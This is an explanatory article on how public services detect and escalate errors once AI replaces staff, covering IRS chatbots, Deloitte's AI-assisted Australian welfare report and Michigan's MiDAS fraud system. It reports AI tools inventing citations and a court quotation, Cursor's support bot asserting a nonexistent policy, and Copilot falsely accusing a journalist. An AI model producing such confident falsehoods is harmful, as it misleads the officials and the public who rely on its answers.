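# Error detection and escalation when AI replaces staff in public services

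## How public services catch mistakes, with and without staff

Public bodies issue very large numbers of answers and decisions, such as what a person owes in tax, whether she qualifies for a benefit, or when the city will mend a street light. Some of them are wrong. For a long time, staff produced these answers and other staff did most of the correcting. Agencies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States now hand part of the work to automated systems. The US Government Accountability Office's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that automation handled 41% of the phone calls that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) answered in the 2026 tax season, up from 34% a year earlier, while the number that staff answered fell from 8.9 million to 5.7 million.

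Correcting mistakes depends on error detection and escalation. Error detection is any process by which someone learns that an output was wrong, before or after it takes effect. Escalation means passing a case from an automated system or a junior worker to someone with the knowledge and authority to correct it. Without escalation, a clerk who spots a mistake but cannot change the record has no way to get it corrected.

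### One wrong answer in a staffed service

Suppose a taxpayer phones the IRS to ask how much would clear her debt, and the clerk is about to give her a figure that is too low.

A clerk may catch a mistake herself because a figure does not fit the rest of the account. Front-line staff have some freedom to act on such doubts. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws on Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, teachers, police officers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people, and whose discretion lets them adapt decisions to complex or novel cases. An IRS clerk who cannot settle an inquiry fills in a referral form, which a lead clerk or manager must review within three business days. There were about 516,000 of these referrals in fiscal year 2024, according to *The IRS Can Improve the Process Used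 to Refer Taxpayer Inquiries* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

Even if a clerk doesn't doubt a wrong answer, a supervisor may later hear the call. The IRS keeps recordings for 60 days, and a quality team listens to a statistical sample. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) reviewed 200 recordings from early 2025 and found inaccurate information in 14. A manager who learns of such an error must assign the employee corrective work, such as a tutorial video. This mainly helps later callers, and it doesn't always help them, since the IRS's own quality reports listed the same common errors from October 2020 to July 2025.

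The taxpayer comes next and may object when another bill arrives, but many people in her position do not. In a survey that the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman commissioned in April 2016, 90% of people thought one should complain about a bad service, but only 36% of those unhappy with a public service had done so. The most common reason for not complaining was a belief that it makes no difference.

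If a claimant objects to a decision, a colleague of the official who made it reviews the file. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calls this step mandatory reconsideration, and claimants can ask for it if they think the department has made an error or missed evidence. They can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* show that about 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions on this disability benefit led to an appeal. In 19% of those appeals, the department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, so lodging the appeal was enough to get the file reopened. Tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions.

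These checks sometimes fail. When TIGTA asked one IRS division for a sample of 54 referral forms, staff could not find 28 of them, and the other 26 lacked essential details such as the final resolution. A fair comparison has to measure AI against how staffed services actually perform.

### Four kinds of automated system

The oldest kind of automated service in common use is interactive voice response (IVR), a phone system that answers callers by menu or speech recognition. Callers generally know when they are stuck in a phone menu. The US Postal Service has had an IVR system since 1996. It can track a parcel or look up a post office, and it transfers callers to an agent for most matters that need expertise.

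A rule-based decision system applies fixed conditions to data. For example, it might flag a claim if the income the claimant reported differs from the employer's figure. Often there is no conversation, and the claimant just receives a letter at the end. A bad rule causes the same mistake in every case that meets its conditions, and the letter looks as official as a correct one.

Scripted chatbots match a user's words to prepared replies. The IRS's debt-collection chatbot works this way and uses no generative AI. TIGTA auditors typed 53 keywords into it for *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), and for 44 of them it either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. Some replies consisted of programming code. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied a keyword-matching chatbot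 for Atlanta's 311 service, which takes non-emergency requests. One resident with a broken sidewalk had to call it a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. Failures like these are frustrating but easy to notice.

The newest kind is a language model that answers questions using official web pages. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A search step finds the passages on government websites that best match the question, and the model writes an answer from them. This ties the answer to an official source, an advantage over a model working from its training alone. But the search can return the wrong page, and the model can drop a condition or combine two rules that apply to different people. No official has written or approved the answer the user reads.

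### Why fluent text hides its errors

A plausible error is a wrong output that has the form, tone and detail of a correct one. People make plausible errors too, but someone out of her depth tends to hesitate, put the caller on hold, or write a vague or badly spelt letter. In some of the inaccurate calls in its sample, TIGTA found that the representative had not asked enough questions to understand the problem. A reviewer can hear this fault on a recording, and a caller may well sense it. Such signs are a rough guide to how far to trust a person's answer, but they don't help with a language model's answer, because its prose is equally polished whether the content is right or wrong.

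Researchers who grade machine text score fluency and factual accuracy separately, because a false sentence can read smoothly. The grading instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, tell the judge to ignore accuracy when scoring fluency. Models can also be poor judges of text they could easily produce. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models translated competently in well-resourced languages but did little better than chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and they tended to accept it. This is only indirect evidence, since judging grammar is very different from applying tax law, but it is a reason for caution about using one model to check another's answers.

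*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible error in customer service at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The company's AI support agent, which signed itself "Sam", told customers that a login fault was expected behaviour under a single-device policy that did not exist. Customers took the reply for the company's official position because it came through the official channel, and public complaints and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed.

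### Which checks survive when AI answers

When a language model answers a taxpayer's question instead of a clerk, the clerk's doubt is the first safeguard lost. Designers can try to build a substitute, such as a rule that makes the system decline to answer or call in a person when it is likely to be wrong. Without one, a wrong figure goes out to the taxpayer. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises Alkhatib and Bernstein's theory that a street-level bureaucrat can reflect on a novel case while deciding it, whereas a "street-level algorithm" offers no recourse at the time and improves only later, through new data.

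Supervision by sampling could in principle improve, since a chatbot leaves a written record of every exchange, but only if someone reads it. TIGTA found that the IRS had not assessed the accuracy of its debt-collection chat tools and had no performance measures for them. At the end of a session, the chatbot asks whether the information helped and thanks the user for feedback that will improve the service, but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

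Citizens can still object to mistakes when AI replaces staff, but their objections now have to catch a much larger share of them. If an error looks plausible, a citizen has no reason to object until she gets the bill.

A colleague can then reopen the file only if staff are available to do so. In Atlanta, Zhou and colleagues spoke to a resident whose case the chatbot could not find by its number. A 311 representative found it over the phone and explained its status. At the IRS, the number of staff handling debt-collection chats had fallen from 159 to 127 by July 2025. Appeal bodies usually hear challenges to formal decisions, but a chatbot's answer to a question is more often advice, so there may be no decision to appeal.

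### Errors made, noticed and fixed

How many mistakes a service leaves standing depends on a chain of three quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that someone notices (*n*), and the share of noticed errors that reach someone who can fix them (*r*). If everyone who can fix an error does so, the share of all outputs that stay wrong is

*e* × (1 − *n* × *r*).

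The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the chain behaves over a million answers.

| | AI system | Staffed service |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100,000 (10%) | 150,000 (15%) |
| Errors noticed | 30,000 (30%) | 90,000 (60%) |
| Noticed errors fixed | 15,000 (50%) | 72,000 (80%) |
| Errors left standing | 85,000 | 78,000 |

The AI system makes a third fewer mistakes than the staffed service but leaves 7,000 more people with a wrong answer. To match the staffed service through accuracy alone, it would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 9.2%. It could also do so at 10% if people noticed 44% of its errors instead of 30%. At an error rate of 5%, the AI system would leave fewer people with a wrong answer than this staffed service even if nobody noticed any of its errors.

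The sum counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. A wrong opening time costs someone a bus fare, while a wrong debt figure may cost them months of interest. An error fixed the same day also does less harm than one left uncorrected for a year.

The larger difficulty is that agencies seldom know *n* or *r*. They can estimate *e* by checking a sample of answers, as some do for their staff. To estimate *n*, they would have to trace whether anyone else ever noticed the errors in that sample. Public records of AI failures cannot supply the missing figures. Among 695 reported incidents, Wang and colleagues counted 152 in which an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people, 42 in which an attempt to stop the system or reach a person failed, and 42 in which those affected could get no effective repair. They warn that these counts describe what was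 recorded, not how often such failures happen. The records also omit any error that nobody ever noticed.

### When giving up counts as success

Agencies keep plenty of figures on whether callers reach staff. Containment means that a contact ends in the automated system without reaching staff, and deflection means sending a caller to an automated or online service instead of to staff. Both have legitimate uses. A caller who wants a post office's opening hours gains nothing by queueing for an agent, and answering automatically saves the agent's time.

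USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) examined the Postal Service's phone system, which was meant to contain 80% of calls and had reached 78%. That rate was too high because the Postal Service counted every call not transferred to an agent as contained, even if the caller hung up with the problem unresolved. In most contained calls, the caller hung up before the closing thank-you message. The Postal Service could not tell from its data which of these callers had heard what they needed and which had lost patience. The data also would not show whether a caller had hung up satisfied with a wrong answer.

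IRS chat records have the same weakness. Staff close each chat under one of three codes. One of them, "resolved or deflected", covers both taxpayers whose questions they answered and those they referred to another part of the agency. The IRS excluded from its analysis anyone who abandoned a chat before reaching staff. TIGTA included them and classed 54% of roughly 636,000 chats in 2023 and 2024 as unresolved, but cautioned that the data were too poor for an exact count. Abandoned chats about tripled, from 33,781 to 103,057. In Atlanta, a city official told Zhou and colleagues that the case system automatically closes chatbot reports at a set deadline, even if nobody has dealt with them.

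Headline figures for staffed lines can also overstate how good the service is. TIGTA (2025) found that the 88% level of service and three-minute average wait that the IRS reported for the 2024 filing season covered only 33 phone lines, which handled about two-thirds of the calls that staff answered. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that takes up taxpayers' problems, recommends in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* that the IRS measure whether chatbots and voice bots resolved the person's issue. The IRS replied that it already runs satisfaction surveys. These surveys are weak protection against plausible errors, because a person who has just received a wrong answer that sounds right has every reason to be satisfied.

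### Explaining, correcting and compensating

An agency accountable for a wrong answer has three separate duties: to explain to the person what happened and why, to correct the record or the decision, and to compensate for the loss the error caused. An agency can meet one and neglect the others. For example, the IRS might fix a taxpayer's balance the day she calls, but never tell her where the wrong figure came from and leave her to pay the interest that built up while she believed it.

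US taxpayers have a right to clear explanations of IRS decisions about their accounts, as TIGTA notes. Somebody can ask a clerk to explain an answer, but if a language model gave it, the agency may have a transcript and still be unable to say why the model produced it. The company that supplied the model may never have seen the case. Wang and colleagues argue that part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the system, because the configuration determines what a person can see, stop or undo when the system fails. The agency can blame its supplier, and the supplier can point to a notice that users should check important information. An accountability gap exists where harm has occurred but no person or body can be made to explain, correct or pay for it.

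## Deloitte's AI-assisted report for the Australian government

Public bodies also buy reports from outside firms, whose AI can introduce plausible errors that officials then rely on. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF). Under this framework, a largely automated IT system penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations, for instance by suspending their benefits. A month earlier, DEWR staff had told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that some cancellations of benefits might be unlawful, according to the Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF*.

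Deloitte charged about A$440,000 to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. It delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July. Deloitte found defects in the system and gaps between its rules and the legislation behind them. It also criticised the system's "punitive assumptions of participant non-compliance", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*.

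### How the team used AI

Deloitte (2025) described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which manages the consultancy panel DEWR used to hire the firm. DEWR had agreed to let the team analyse the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool running on DEWR's own cloud account. After the review, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house platform MyAssist for what the firm called publishing tasks. The tasks were to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, staff pasted in the source list and the draft citations and asked the tool to follow a style guide.

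When a language model is asked to complete a citation, it can fill in a missing title or page range with one that looks plausible but isn't real. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

### The invented sources

Deloitte's final report cited a book about Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, that its supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, never wrote. Crawford is a professor of public and constitutional law at the University of Sydney. The book appeared in six footnotes, each with its own page range. The report also cited a second book under her name that does not exist, and an invented 2012 article attributed to another legal scholar, Carolyn Adams. A fourth source was a real article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney, cited under a false title.

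The court case was Deanna Amato's challenge to a debt raised under Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" on who must prove that a debt exists, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judgment. The judge, whose name is Davies, had issued consent orders that contained neither the quotation nor any paragraph with those numbers. Deloitte also gave the case number of an unrelated migration case in three places.

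### How an academic found them

A DEWR official had checked the footnotes before publication. In an email of 1 July 2025, which DEWR (2025) later released under freedom of information law, the official listed broken links in 11 footnotes as "formatting issues". DEWR later confirmed that all the linked sources were genuine. The invented books and articles had no links, so this check could not catch them.

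Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report after DEWR published it. He first noticed Crawford's supposed book on Centrelink, because he had never heard of it and the title seemed outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he "instantaneously knew" it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, published by Castanet). Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

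On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked DEWR about four of the sources, and DEWR demanded an answer from Deloitte by the end of the day. Deloitte's draft press statement said that the content of each cited article was accurate and that "a few titles" did not fully match, although three of the four works did not exist. In a letter to DEWR that evening, the firm wrote that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and did not mention AI. Five days later the journalist raised the invented quotation. A DEWR deputy secretary then told Deloitte to check every reference and related statement, and asked for a personal assurance that the final version would be correct.

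DEWR staff also checked the references one by one and marked 46 of about 140 entries in the final report for review. Many had small faults, such as a wrong year or a superseded edition, but staff could not find the sources for about 20, including all six entries that cited the Centrelink book. Deloitte had also given the wrong number for an Ombudsman report in five footnotes, and staff caught the error in three but passed it in the other two.

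DEWR published a corrected report on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). On its website, DEWR described this as "a small number of corrections". It replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, as DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) now notes. Rudge could see the errors at once but had no power to correct them, and they reached someone with that power only through a newspaper's questions.

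### Why review missed them

The invented citations had the right form, each with an author, a title, a publisher or journal, a year and a page range. Crawford is a real scholar, the named publisher had published one of her books, and she had written blog posts with similar titles.

People who review a consultant's report also read mainly to check whether the findings follow and whether the report answers the brief. Footnotes reassure them, and they are unlikely to look one up unless the sentence it supports seems wrong. The invented quotation read like something a judge in a welfare debt case might have written. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it carefully enough, may have made this worse, as experiments on reviewers suggest.

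Checking citations also takes far longer than generating them. A language model can produce 140 citations in minutes. If a person needs ten minutes to find each source and confirm the page numbers, the same list takes about 23 hours, and checking whether each source supports the claim takes longer still. Before language models, a detailed citation was fair evidence that someone had at least seen the source, because making one up took effort. Reviewers who still treat detail as evidence of this will approve invented sources.

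Rudge's check was quick because he knew the field. A welfare-law specialist who skimmed the reference list before publication might have caught the book just as fast. Other readers had a few clues too. Two web addresses ended in repeated site names joined by plus signs, as links copied from ChatGPT often do. DEWR's checkers marked one of these addresses as accurate.

### Whether the findings can stand

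In the revised version, Deloitte said the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". DEWR agreed that the substance was unaffected. A finding can be true even if a source cited for it does not exist, but whether readers still have reason to believe it depends on what else supports it.

Much of the report drew on Deloitte's own analysis of the code, DEWR's documents and interviews, and citing an invented book does not affect this evidence. According to a summary at APO, a policy research library, the Ombudsman found that DEWR and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had unlawfully cancelled income support under one provision of the social security law. This independently supports the main concern about the system, but it covers only some of what Deloitte found. For the rest, outsiders can't inspect the code analysis or the interview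 records, so they have to trust that the firm did this work carefully, even though the footnotes they could inspect were bad.

The report's legal passages are weaker. Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the false books because the report in effect audited whether DEWR was complying with the law. The principle in the quotation may be sound, but without a real authority for it, DEWR had no more reason to accept it than any other assertion by a consultant.

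If the AI tool had only garbled the formatting of the academic citations, Deloitte could have restored the original sources from the list it had pasted in. The Carney article fits this explanation because the journal, volume and year were right and only the title was wrong. But Deloitte replaced the Centrelink book with a single chapter that Crawford had co-written, although the six footnotes cited pages ranging from 45 to 125. It replaced Adams's supposed article on welfare and personal responsibility with her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office. It seems unlikely that the team had worked from either of the works it first cited. Rudge noticed that the revised report sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, and concluded that the original claim had not rested on any particular source.

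If Deloitte is right that these sources could be removed without affecting the findings, they had never supported the findings, and the first version gave readers a false idea of how much scholarship the report drew on. Rudge called such citations "tokens of legitimacy".

Deloitte had cited Carney, a real source, for a recommendation to build the IT system from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against overly restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that a modular system would make room for human assessment. Correcting the title in the citation did not resolve whether the source supported the recommendation.

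Other people used the report before anyone corrected it. ACOSS, Australia's council of welfare organisations, cited it as confirmation that the framework was "fundamentally flawed". Brookes's *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* was mainly about Deloitte's comparison with other countries. DEWR's checkers found genuine sources for the footnotes on New Zealand, Denmark and the Netherlands, but could not find a source for the footnote on Sweden.

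### Who explained and who paid

Finance officials learned of the errors from the media. Deloitte then told them that AI had caused the errors and that it had told DEWR this. It later clarified that it had not at first admitted to DEWR that it used AI, according to a press report copied by the blog Media Dragon (2025).

The public disclosure was also confusing. In the passage of the revised report quoted by Hindustan Times, Deloitte named the tool that DEWR had approved for analysing code. But Deloitte told Finance that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist on the citations. In their study of AI incidents, Wang and colleagues attribute the invented references to the approved type of tool, which is an easy mistake to make from the disclosure.

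Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR in a letter of 14 October from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton. She accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, or 22% of the total. That figure comes from a Senate hearing described in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted the firm to repay the whole fee.

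Deloitte had protected itself in advance by describing the work, in the opening pages of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), as advisory and not performed to Australian auditing and assurance standards. Despite the document's title, DEWR had not bought assurance in the auditor's sense. Job seekers had no part in the settlement, but the report did not decide anyone's benefits, so its errors did not take money directly from claimants, as some automated welfare decisions have.

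Western Australia reacted more severely to a similar case a year later. It had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a report on merging three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* relays the Guardian's account of the report's invented references and wrong sums, including one in which costs of A$514 million and A$145 million came to A$399 million. Deloitte again insisted that its analysis was valid. In November 2026 the state demanded a full refund and suspended the firm from most government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

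### New contract terms

Australia already had model contract clauses on AI when Deloitte delivered its report. The federal government published them on 17 March 2025, according to *Legal update no. 327* (2025) from AGS, the government's legal service. DEWR had signed the contract three months earlier, but a variation in June gave both sides a chance to add the clauses. The clauses are not mandatory, as Dawson, Clarke and colleagues point out in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (2025).

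The Department of Finance also changed its templates for hiring from its consultancy panels, according to an undated notice to agencies. Agencies now choose whether to allow AI. If they do, the supplier must explain how it will use AI, use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records. Under these terms, Deloitte would have needed DEWR's approval to use MyAssist and ChatGPT on the citations. The duty to check output may add little, since Deloitte's staff had already reviewed the AI output. The records could be more useful, because they would let officials trace an error to the tool that produced it.

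New procurement rules that took effect on 17 November 2025 require officials to consider a supplier's ethical conduct, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing. The finance minister also reports to the Senate twice a year on breaches of the supplier code of conduct. These reports cover only consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, so the Deloitte contract was too small to be included.

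The Treasury went further in July 2026 but only proposed changes, including larger fines and more oversight of consulting firms. Pocock and other critics complained that almost nothing had changed since the scandals, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia proposes overhaul of consulting sector following scandals*.

### Undetected errors in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, use the Deloitte report as an example of an error that nobody noticed in time. Their study, from November 2026, began with 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents. They searched for product names, tags and words in titles, which gave 979 candidates, then removed duplicates and checked the rest against news reports. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed AI system had failed in its interactions with people. When they screened a random sample of 280 records that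 the search had not selected, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all.

The researchers derived 12 kinds of failure from a random sample of 200 of the incidents, revising the definitions over more than 16 rounds. Two of them then tested the definitions by separately coding 139 incidents. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 kinds, which is good for judgements of this sort.

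In 114 of the 152 incidents with an undetected error, a person was directing the AI or working with it at each step, as Deloitte's staff were. The 42 incidents in which a stop or handover failed include one at an Australian telecoms firm, where a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In one of the 42 incidents without effective repair, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted only three days. One incident can fall into several categories, so these counts cannot be added.

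Wang and colleagues warn that the repositories may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in the English-language press, because they hold only publicised incidents. A firm that catches an invented citation before publication has little reason to announce it, so the 114 cases can't show how often human involvement works. People were also involved at each step in 453 of the 695 incidents (65%), so a large share of the undetected errors would come from those incidents even if human involvement made no difference.

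## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud decisions

Automated errors in Michigan took money directly from benefit claimants. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide automatically that claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules called logic trees and contained no language model. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." Michigan's experience is useful here because the agency later reviewed almost 63,000 fraud findings and counted how many it had to reverse.

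The agency planned MiDAS when it was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that it had not collected fraud penalties for over three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). One aim of the system was to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff, according to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette). Soon after the launch, the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. Income from these cases raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

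### From mismatched records to a fraud finding

The process began when MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer reported and the benefits a claimant drew. The agency created some of these mismatches by averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits depends on weekly earnings. If the agency had no credible weekly figures, it spread the total evenly across the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $9,100 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. Averaging gives her $700 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Charette treats as a parallel, raised debts in a similar way.

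The agency decided that Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014. It demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. The judge saw evidence in her file that her earnings had been averaged. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method but doesn't establish that the finding was wrong.

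MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. The program could not judge intent. Certain answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if she added that she had not meant to give false information.

The questionnaire did not state the facts behind the suspicion or warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to make both clear and to have an examiner review each decision. But CSG had also advised the agency to offer fewer answers that cleared a claimant, and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

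MiDAS usually made its fraud findings at night. It then sent the claimant a bill and two notices that had the same title and form number but different contents. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the state and federal tax authorities hand over the claimant's tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the claimant's wages. Carr reports that people lost homes and vehicles, went bankrupt and still fail credit checks.

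### Silence counted as guilt

The questionnaire could have been a cheap way to detect errors, since claimants usually know better than anyone which weeks they worked. But the agency treated a failure to reply as proof of intentional fraud, which created more errors because people who had never seen the questions would not reply either.

MiDAS reopened cases from as far back as 2007, so some of those accused of fraud had long since stopped drawing benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier Sixth Circuit appeal in the same case, the plaintiffs said many of the online accounts MiDAS sent messages to were dormant. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters in her account unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. Claimants had agreed to check their accounts and keep their addresses current, so some were partly to blame for missing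 messages, but a missed message is not evidence of fraud.

Michelle Davison had moved, and a notice from Michigan's unemployment agency was returned as undeliverable in November 2014. She phoned the agency in December with her new address, but it never resent the questionnaire. In January 2015 it issued a fraud finding, which Davison says she did not receive. She learned of the debt when the agency took her federal tax refund, and she won a late appeal in 2017.

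MiDAS could treat claimants as not having replied even when they had. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

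### Phone lines and appeal deadlines

Claimants who phoned the agency often could not get through. The state auditor found that it left 89% of calls unanswered in two separate week-long periods, according to Michigan Building Trades' *News Briefs* (2016). The agency objected that the auditor had counted every attempt, and said the share fell to 50% when only unique calls were counted, according to a statement from the Michigan House Democrats. Callers gave up on hold in 28% of the calls it did answer. In one August, the agency answered fewer than 10% of more than a million calls while preparing to lay off more staff, Cournoyer writes in *Jobless Feel Pain as Michigan Cuts Unemployment Workers*.

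Reaching staff did not necessarily help. Collections staff told callers with questions about a fraud finding or an appeal to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The head of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop collection, according to the district court's March 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

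Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to a judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. But many learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline had passed, and the agency did not mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. Teddy Broe, whose notices had gone to an online account he no longer used, appealed nine months after the finding. The agency seized his tax refunds the next month and at first rejected his appeal as late, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It later decided in his favour and returned the money.

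Appealing on time did not always prevent collection either. Grant Bauserman promptly contested a bill for $19,910. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, after reviewing the information he had submitted, the agency declared its findings void.

The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to an audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period (4,955 of roughly 67,700) were resolved through appeals.

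### Warnings before the switch-off

Judges who heard those appeals were among the first to notice problems. In April 2014, one judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, after the agency's representative confirmed that he had truthfully reported quitting his job. The judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. Other judges found that MiDAS had not considered records that claimants had submitted. The Free Press traced some of these errors to data lost or corrupted in the move from the old mainframe, and CSG had reported in May 2014 that the documents for transferred cases were often no longer available.

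Each ruling corrected one person's case, but the agency kept making automatic findings for another 15 months. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice went "unheeded". It is unclear which director he told.

By July 2015 the press was reporting the complaints. Kruth (2015), in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*, described George Patterson, a millwright who had to clear his name before a judge. He had recorded his benefits in a ledger and kept 10 to 15 years of paperwork, which gave him a better defence than most claimants could have put together.

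Staff finally told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and she turned off the automatic decisions in August. In September, a US Labor Department official wrote to her that an automated system is not allowed to make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The Labor Department formally found a violation in November.

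### Error rates with and without staff

The agency then reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

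News reports and court documents often give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from the first stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases, as reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as automated ones, so human review probably helped. But the agency had not assigned cases to the two groups at random. The cases that involved staff also involved contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from evidence the claimants supplied, whoever made the decision. The 44% error rate is also not a human baseline, meaning the error rate of staff doing the same task themselves, because MiDAS had already picked out these cases as suspicious.

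A 44% error rate is still very high for a check meant to protect people from false accusations. One reason is that staff applied the same logic trees as the program. In Davison's file, staff names appear beside all but one of the steps, yet she still received a fraud finding over a questionnaire she says she never saw. Examiners also worked from records with the same gaps. Automation bias may also have contributed. Charette compares MiDAS with automated disability ratings for US veterans, where staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million assessments even though the system was overestimating what veterans should receive.

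Staff had only a slight role in some cases. A worker opened each of Cole's two cases, and MiDAS then moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings in another plaintiff's case, but the file showed automatic changes made between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency's main defence was that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. An interim count in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives this some support, since the agency owed a refund in only 13% of reversed cases. But in many of the other cases it had not yet collected any of the penalty, so the lack of a refund doesn't show that the original bill was right. And where the penalty was four times the overpayment, as in Cole's case, four-fifths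 of the bill depended on whether the person had intended fraud.

### Nine years to a settlement

Claimants brought several lawsuits. In the settlement of the first federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection on automated findings and review them. The agency also promised clearer forms and no collection while an appeal was pending, according to its statement *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but the refunds did not cover losses such as a foreclosed home.

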